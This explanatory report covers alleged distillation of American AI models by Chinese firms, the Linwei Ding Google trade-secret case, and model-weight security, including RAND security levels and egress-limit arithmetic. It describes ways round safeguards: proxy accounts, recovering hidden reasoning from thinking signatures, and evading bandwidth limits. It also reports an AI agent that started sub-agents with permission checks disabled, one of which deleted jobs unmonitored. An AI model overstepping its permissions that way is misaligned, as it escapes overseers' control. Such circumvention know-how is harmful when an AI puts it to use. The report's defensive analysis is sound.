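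Both companies also found a way around Anthropic's protection for reasoning traces. Claude's API withholds the raw trace and returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Claude retrieve the trace later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the full text.

Anthropic says Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract developers whose conversations it could use. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, but a company might offer a free trial for many other reasons.

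Real customers' questions are useful to a company copying a model because, as Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying logged conversations from data vendors, which would have given it both the questions and Claude's answers. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own source, a proxy service run through a shell company, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own.

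### What the US government alleges

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The six do not include Xiaomi or SenseTime.

| Company and the models it was improving | Period alleged | American models named, among others |
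|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, K3) | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-oss-20b, Grok Code Fast-1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro |
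| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 |

The advisory also says that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which had already said that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The full cost of developing V3 was therefore higher, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

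The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This means only that the government probably knew about the copying, which is the fifth of the six steps described earlier, "merely known about". The agencies do not claim that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped with the copying, or say which officials knew or when they found out. If they were using the standard scale of US intelligence, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reads the phrase as awareness, not direction, and finds the caution notable in a document so specific about technique. Awareness is also a weak claim, since any official who followed the news would have known of the accusations for well over a year.

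CNAS notes that the three campaigns Anthropic described in February used similar methods, and suggests that they were "possibly coordinated". But the companies may simply have used the same suppliers. Anthropic's September report says that some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and concludes that different organisations often use the same proxy networks.

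The relayed conversations are evidence against state direction. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including cameras outside military sites. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords and keys belonging to several Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police, and from someone handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. All of this material reached Anthropic's servers, and a government directing the operation would have had good reason to keep its army's and police's data away from an American company. These cases show that people working for the Chinese state use the accused companies' models, but not that the state directs those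 companies.

### Dates that don't fit

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek can't all be right. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). Another is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, so it couldn't have used either model to train them. Apart from GPT-4 and its variants, every model on the list came out after the original R1.

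Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, which could have used Claude 3.7 but was still too early for GPT-5. It kept updating V3 until December 2025, when it released V3.2, which could have used both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it did, the campaign lasted well beyond mid-2025, and R1 gained nothing from the newest models. The agencies probably combined evidence from a longer campaign and gave the wrong end date. The distillation may still have happened, but outsiders can check very little in the advisory, so an error in one of the few checkable details is a reason to be careful with the rest.

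The list for DeepSeek also omits o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI offered while DeepSeek was developing R1. If DeepSeek extracted hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI in that period, they most likely came from o1, so the advisory does not clearly support the accusation that started the dispute.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*, 2025). Moonshot could download it and run it on its own computers without an account or a transfer station, so the advisory's complaint about "restricted proprietary functionalities" hardly applies. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and from which a leading developer could have learned little in 2025. The agencies seem to have listed every American model that appeared in their evidence, whether or not copying it would have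 been useful or improper.

### Did Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

The advisory strengthens Kratsios's charge, saying that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. About five weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic had responded by shutting off access for everyone. Given this timeline, Lambert thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV says Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, but offers no proof.

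Moonshot could have afforded to collect Fable's answers. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used for R1-distill, about 4.3 billion tokens, would cost roughly $215,000, and Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May. At the average rate Anthropic reports for Moonshot, collecting 800,000 exchanges would take a little over three days. Moonshot could therefore have collected a useful amount of Fable data quickly and used it late in K3's training, but Lambert argues that such data would have come too late to explain why K3 is good.

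Anthropic's own report does not clearly support the government here. It says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. In Moonshot's case, the report says the vast majority of relayed requests went to Opus. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but neither the government nor Anthropic has made it public.

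### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February by matching internet addresses, examining infrastructure and request metadata (information sent along with each prompt), and in some cases comparing findings with other firms. It used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

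If these descriptions are accurate, the link to the companies is strong, because a match to named employees is much better evidence than a Chinese internet address. But Anthropic describes the evidence without publishing it. For a network of fake dating apps in the same September report, it lists domain names, an internet address and software packages that other investigators can look up, but it publishes no such list for the distillation campaigns. It also doesn't name the shell company that it says belongs to MiniMax. With the name, a journalist might be able to test that claim using company records.

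There are legitimate reasons to withhold details. Copiers could use them to avoid detection next time, and the logs contain other people's private data. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but readers still can't check its claims for themselves.

The advisory is only partly independent confirmation. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models, dates and skills but do not explain how they know. Some of the detail probably came from Anthropic, since The Next Web reports that the agencies also describe the prompts for imagined reasoning that Anthropic had reported in February. But the agencies also name models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic could not have seen most of the traffic to those models, so the agencies must have had other sources, perhaps those companies.

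Outsiders can examine the models themselves. Users reported that Kimi K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the same when he wrote the beginning of K3's reply. The post's own tests found that K3 behaves the same whether or not it is told that it is Claude, so any Claude material in its training has probably blended into a single character. Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers trained them directly on Claude's output, including its reasoning. That is a more direct cause than stray AI text on the web, and it fits Anthropic's account of Moonshot. These tests can't show which Claude model the text came from, how much of it there was or whether Moonshot got it by fraud.

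### Are the numbers large enough to matter?

The February accusation attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which is few compared with the roughly one million prompts that Lambert says are usual for supervised fine-tuning. He thought the exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He may be understating their value, because the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples. The 150,000 exchanges could have been useful for a narrow purpose, such as training a reward model, but they could not have supplied most of a leading model's knowledge.

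The figures for Moonshot and MiniMax were far larger. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for the two companies together. He considers that enough to improve a model meaningfully, because his institute's Olmo 3 model used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens.

CNAS uses this estimate but applies it to all three companies. It argues that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" R1's fine-tuning set, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. A third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also unequal. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set.

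On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 230 times as many as the R1 set. That seems like too much to use for fine-tuning. The exchanges were probably shorter than Lambert assumed, or most never became separate training examples. When a model works on a programming task, every step can be a new exchange, so one training example may contain dozens of exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research, including work on the design of its models. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals may include questions they relayed mainly to give their customers better answers.

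Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. Even if the finding is right, it shows only that a developer could benefit greatly from this much data. How much these companies benefited depends on how they used the data, and the exchange counts don't measure that.

### What the companies and Beijing say

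The companies have said very little. None of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios's July accusation when NDTV reported it. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible American sanctions has reasons not to discuss its training data even if it did nothing wrong.

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations more than once. Its embassy in Washington called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In July the Commerce Ministry responded to the charge against Moonshot. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to a translation by Georgetown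 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The two arguments are compatible, but the second suggests that Beijing was not confident everyone believed the first.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the September advisory the day after its release. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said distillation was a neutral method used by developers everywhere and called the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair. The statement does not mention fake accounts, stolen payment cards or relayed customer data. AP's *China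 hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

Chinese state media and academics have mainly questioned Washington's evidence and motives. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complains that the advisory provided no evidence. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used distillation to unite Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda. That could well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

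The ministry's best argument is that American companies distil Chinese models too, and it is right that they do. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. However, Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids access from China and says the copiers got around the ban by fraud. The double standard is clearer within the United States. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried in 2022 and 2023 about breaking the rule against training rival models on an API's answers. The worry faded in 2024, and no provider took action against them.

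### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS reasons similarly, saying it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to put so much effort into something that didn't pay off. Their effort is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but not that it is the core, because companies also put effort into things that are merely useful, especially when they are cheap.

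CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former engineer at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. CNAS notes that China has fewer companies selling expert-written training data than the United States does, and suggests that developers use American models to fill the gap. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* disputes the importance of this gap, arguing that a data industry is easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers would appear if developers needed them. On this view, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for some companies.

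Lambert's main objection is that much of the improvement in developers' best models now comes from reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in that stage goes into the model's own attempts, which another company's model can't produce. Distillation gives a model a good start in a new field, but a long process of filtering, polishing and reinforcement learning follows. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher, and open projects, including his own institute's, have often had better results with a smaller one. He concludes that distillation is becoming less important. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that it is helpful but "far from being the primary driver", and rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Lambert also has an interest here, since he builds open models that depend on synthetic data.

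Part of Lambert's case has weakened. He dismissed the use of Claude as a grader during reinforcement learning partly because Anthropic had reported so few samples. Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges in a single fortnight to DeepSeek, about 80 times its February figure, and says that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude as a grader. His other reasons still apply, namely that grading by another model is unreliable and that the most expensive models cost too much to use at every step.

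CNAS admits that nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding and science are easier to distil, or perhaps because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that customers pay for. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models now match American ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Distillation could have narrowed it, but so could better Chinese research or more chips.

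Lambert thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will overtake American ones through distillation. At one point Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later ruled the possibility out, saying in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

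The benefit probably also varies between companies. Interconnected expects independent developers to suffer most if they lose access, and large technology companies to suffer less because they have so much data of their own. Yet the largest campaign Anthropic reports came from Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies. Either Alibaba depends on Claude more than its size suggests, or it could manage without distilling but does it because it is cheap.

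## Have states broken into AI companies to steal models?

In none of the best-known cases is a state confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights. To get them, a state would have to break into the developer's systems or find an insider who could copy the file, because distillation only produces an imitation of the model. Hackers have tried to get into OpenAI, which suspects they were based in China, and thieves have taken research secrets from both OpenAI and Google.

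### Break-ins and attempted break-ins

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, reporting that the hacker had read a forum where employees discussed their latest work but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published the evidence for that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, later warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government from stealing its secrets, but his warning was about what China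 might do and is not evidence of who carried out the 2023 breach.

The best-documented attempt by suspected state hackers came in 2024. That May, the security firm Proofpoint described phishing emails sent to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. The emails came from a free account and used an AI-related pretext to get recipients to open an attached archive. The archive would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an outsider control the victim's computer. Proofpoint called the group behind the emails UNK_SweetSpecter.

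In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter had targeted its employees with emails to their work and personal addresses. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages. OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. OpenAI also found that the group had used ChatGPT to research targets and software flaws.

The evidence that a government was behind the campaign is weaker than the evidence that it targeted OpenAI. SugarGh0st is a variant of Gh0st RAT, which Chinese-speaking hackers have used for many years, but Gh0st RAT's code is public, so anyone can adapt it. Researchers at Cisco had found SugarGh0st in an earlier attack on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, a target more likely to interest spies than criminals. Proofpoint said it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence, and OpenAI called the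 group only a "suspected" China-based adversary. Nobody has shown what the hackers would have looked for if an employee had opened the file.

The most serious claim of theft is also the vaguest. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, reported that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a top American technology company. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the firm learned of the case while talking to national security officials and data centre operators. TIME does not name the company or the thief, or say what kind of intellectual property was stolen. The headline's warning that every AI data centre is vulnerable to China does not show that China carried out this theft.

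In April 2026 outsiders used one of Anthropic's most capable models without permission, but did not steal it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which Anthropic pays to produce and check training material, exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The company says nobody took weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls what is probably the same incident a "breach of Anthropic's systems", which is an overstatement if Anthropic's account is right.

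Neither account connects the contractors with a state. The case still matters for state theft because the contractors' requests went through the labelling companies' platform instead of Anthropic's ordinary API, which avoided the normal checks on customers. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one such contractor could have collected answers for distillation without setting up fake accounts.

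### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where the company trains its models. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account.

Published counts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages. The smaller figure probably covers only the pages that contained trade secrets.

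The documents Ding took explained how to build the machine that trains a model. They covered how Google's own AI chips work, how its software joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and how its network cards move data between them. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and did not mention model weights in describing them.

While at Google, Ding worked for two Chinese companies. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu, and from October 2022 to March 2023 he was in China helping it raise money. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that mentions the founders' experience with Google's computing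 platform and says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

His method required no hacking skill. He already had permission to read the documents, and he moved the text in a form that Google's systems did not block.

### Espionage or theft?

American law has two offences for a case like Ding's, and prosecutors charged him with seven counts of each, one for every category of secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) explains that the offences differ mainly in who the thief expects will benefit from the theft.

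| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the theft will benefit that person economically and injure the owner | That the theft will benefit the government |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational |
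| Must a government take part? | No | No |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Suppose an engineer steals chip designs for a private company in Arvania, the invented country from earlier. That is theft of trade secrets. If he knows the company will use the designs to build a computer for the Arvanian army, it is economic espionage, even if no officer asked him for anything.

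Ding argued before his trial that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in April 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The judge ruled that it was enough for Ding to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, even if no government was involved and he never handed the secrets to anyone. But the judge already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than to take a business opportunity it offered.

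In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The FBI's head of counterintelligence said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Much of the evidence for a link to the state came from late 2023, when Ding applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai that encourages skilled people to come to China, and wrote that he would help bring the country's computing power up to international standards. Prosecutors also said he intended to help two state-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

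The dates were decisive. At trial, the government had argued that Ding committed the theft by uploading files between May 2022 and April 2023. The judge could not see how Ding's plans in September or October 2023 proved what he had intended in April. Prosecutors replied that Ding had meant to work with Chinese state bodies from the beginning, and that the December download was part of the same crime. The judge answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

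On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), says there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In June the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

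The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. The espionage charges required them to prove only that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, and the judge found that they had failed to do so for the period they had chosen. The acquittal has less bearing on December 2023, when Ding was seeking business with the Chinese state and downloaded the files again. Prosecutors might have had a stronger case if they had charged that download as a separate theft.

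On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, much less than the charges had suggested. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for such a "systematic" theft. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the theft convictions.

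In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The State Department can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the sanctions add little to the evidence heard in court. On the scale of state involvement used earlier, the Ding case is at the last step, "not shown".

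### Could a state have stolen weights without anyone noticing?

Google said in February 2026 that it had recently seen no direct attacks on leading models by APT groups. That is consistent with OpenAI's report about SweetSpecter, which sent its emails to OpenAI employees, not Google's, almost two years earlier.

A successful theft might go unnoticed, because the thief only makes a copy and the developer's service carries on as usual. An intelligence agency could then secretly run the stolen model on its own computers for years. Criminals who steal data usually reveal themselves by selling it or demanding a ransom, but a state has no need to do either. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weaker evidence that no theft has happened than it would be for a crime that victims readily notice, such as bank robbery.

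The copying campaigns against Claude are some evidence that Chinese companies do not have its weights. A company with its own copy of Claude would have had little reason to query it through thousands of accounts, as Anthropic says Alibaba did. The campaigns are not evidence against theft by a government agency that kept the model to itself, or against theft of an older model that Alibaba no longer wanted to copy.

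The size of the file is another reason to doubt that thefts have been common, though how much the size protects a model depends on who is trying to steal it.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND's study on protecting model weights sorts attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

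| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
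| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Besides money, attackers at the top two levels have the powers of a state agency, which can tap communications cables, send people to take jobs at the target company and protect its hackers from arrest. At SL5, they may also know techniques years ahead of anything public. Attackers' budgets rise a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, which is one reason a developer that could stop an ordinary state operation might still lose its weights to a state that made stealing them a priority.

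The security levels measure an attacker's effort, and states don't always make their best effort. SweetSpecter's emails came from suspected state hackers but took little effort, and an email filter was enough to stop them. A developer at SL3 can probably defeat much state hacking, but it can't count on defeating an operation to which a state has assigned a hundred people for a year.

A developer's security level also depends on its weakest point. A company with excellent network security still falls short of SL4 if a cleaner can walk out with a disk or a supplier's software gives outsiders a way in. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, and a developer has to defend against every one that an attacker at the relevant level could use.

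### How the size of a model protects it

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. The file is

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

At 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection, a thief would need about 44 hours to send two terabytes. A faster connection would shorten the time proportionally.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
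| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

A data centre's normal connection is at least as fast as the one in the first row, so without a limit a thief could copy the model within an hour. A developer can set a low limit because a model's normal output is tiny compared with the model itself. If a group of servers writes 100,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes each, it sends only 3.2 megabits a second. The developer could cap all outgoing traffic from those servers at 10 megabits a second without customers noticing. A thief who used all the remaining capacity would need 27 days, and the servers would send three times as much data as usual throughout that time.

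The limit therefore gives the security team time to notice the theft and cut the connection. It doesn't stop an undetected thief, although the developer may well have released a better model by the end of a 185-day transfer.

Thieves have several ways around a limit. They can shrink the file by rounding each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the 44 hours to 11. They can split the file across many connections, so the developer has to limit the total as well as each connection. Someone with physical access can avoid the network by copying the file onto a drive, since 2 terabytes fits on one the size of a matchbox. Researchers also need to move models quickly between data centres, and a thief might use any fast link the developer allows for this.

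The limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets. If Ding's 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes each, they would total 1.4 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can send in under two minutes. He spread his uploads over a year, so no single day's traffic would have looked unusual. The difference in size may help explain why the known thefts from AI companies are of documents and conversations.

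### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

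Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* adds that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, and that RAND did not respond to questions. (The hacking in that headline is a separate matter.) Without access, assessors can't test whether a control works, so their rating could be too low or too high. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is probably too small to mean much.

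Anthropic's reply does not refute the main point, which the company had already conceded. Its August 2026 risk report says that its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. A commentary on the report, also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic believes that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic calls its standard of protection ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is close to RAND's similarly named SL3. RAND's level includes insiders, while Anthropic's leaves out the most capable of them, so the description "at or just below SL3" fits quite well.

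The report lists ten controls on the weights, including a limit on outgoing traffic like the one in the example. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights, lets only approved programs run, and makes administrators of its cloud systems log in again every hour. But the public version withholds caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the traffic limit has known weaknesses.

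Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover any of these agents, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Quiet copying would have been harder to discover. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would very probably have prevented it, but some use of its sensitive computers remains unmonitored.

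Anthropic expects the problem to get worse because it is adding computing capacity from many suppliers, some less secure than others, and because it thinks attackers' abilities are growing faster than its defences. It also argues that its measures against distillation make theft more attractive, because a company that can no longer buy access through a proxy or learn much from Claude's answers has more reason to steal the weights. The argument is plausible for states, but most of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation would probably find breaking into a data centre much harder than opening fake accounts.

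Some of the companies' research may now be as sensitive as their weights. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's warning that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data. A mathematical method might fill only a few pages, so limiting outgoing traffic would not delay its theft.

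### What better security would cost

Rosen says that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the models. These measures would slow research, because engineers need the weights to change and test a model, often many times a day. Engineers without access would have to wait for those who have it, and somebody would have to inspect all new code and data before it went into computers with no internet connection.

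A company that sells its model online can't isolate it completely, because the model has to receive customers' questions and send back answers. The company can put the weights behind a narrow connection that carries only text. This is fairly easy for a finished model but much harder for one that hundreds of researchers are still working on, and a rival would usually want the unfinished model most.

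Rosen expects a real economic cost but gives no figure, and the cost would depend heavily on how a company organised the work. The experts in the Financial Times account blame the present weaknesses on expense, competition between developers and a lack of government involvement. A developer that tightened its security alone would progress more slowly while its rivals kept their pace. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help them by sharing its expertise and its classified assessments of who is trying to break in.

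## Have states tampered with the software that AI developers use?

Google has tied the March 2026 compromise of axios, a free code library, to a group linked to North Korea. OpenAI was using axios in preparing its Mac apps for release, but axios is general-purpose software with many other users. Two attacks on LiteLLM, a library made specifically for calling AI models, were more closely connected to AI, but neither has been linked to a state. Criminals tampered with LiteLLM a week before the axios compromise, and somebody still unidentified did so again in October.

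### How code reaches an AI developer

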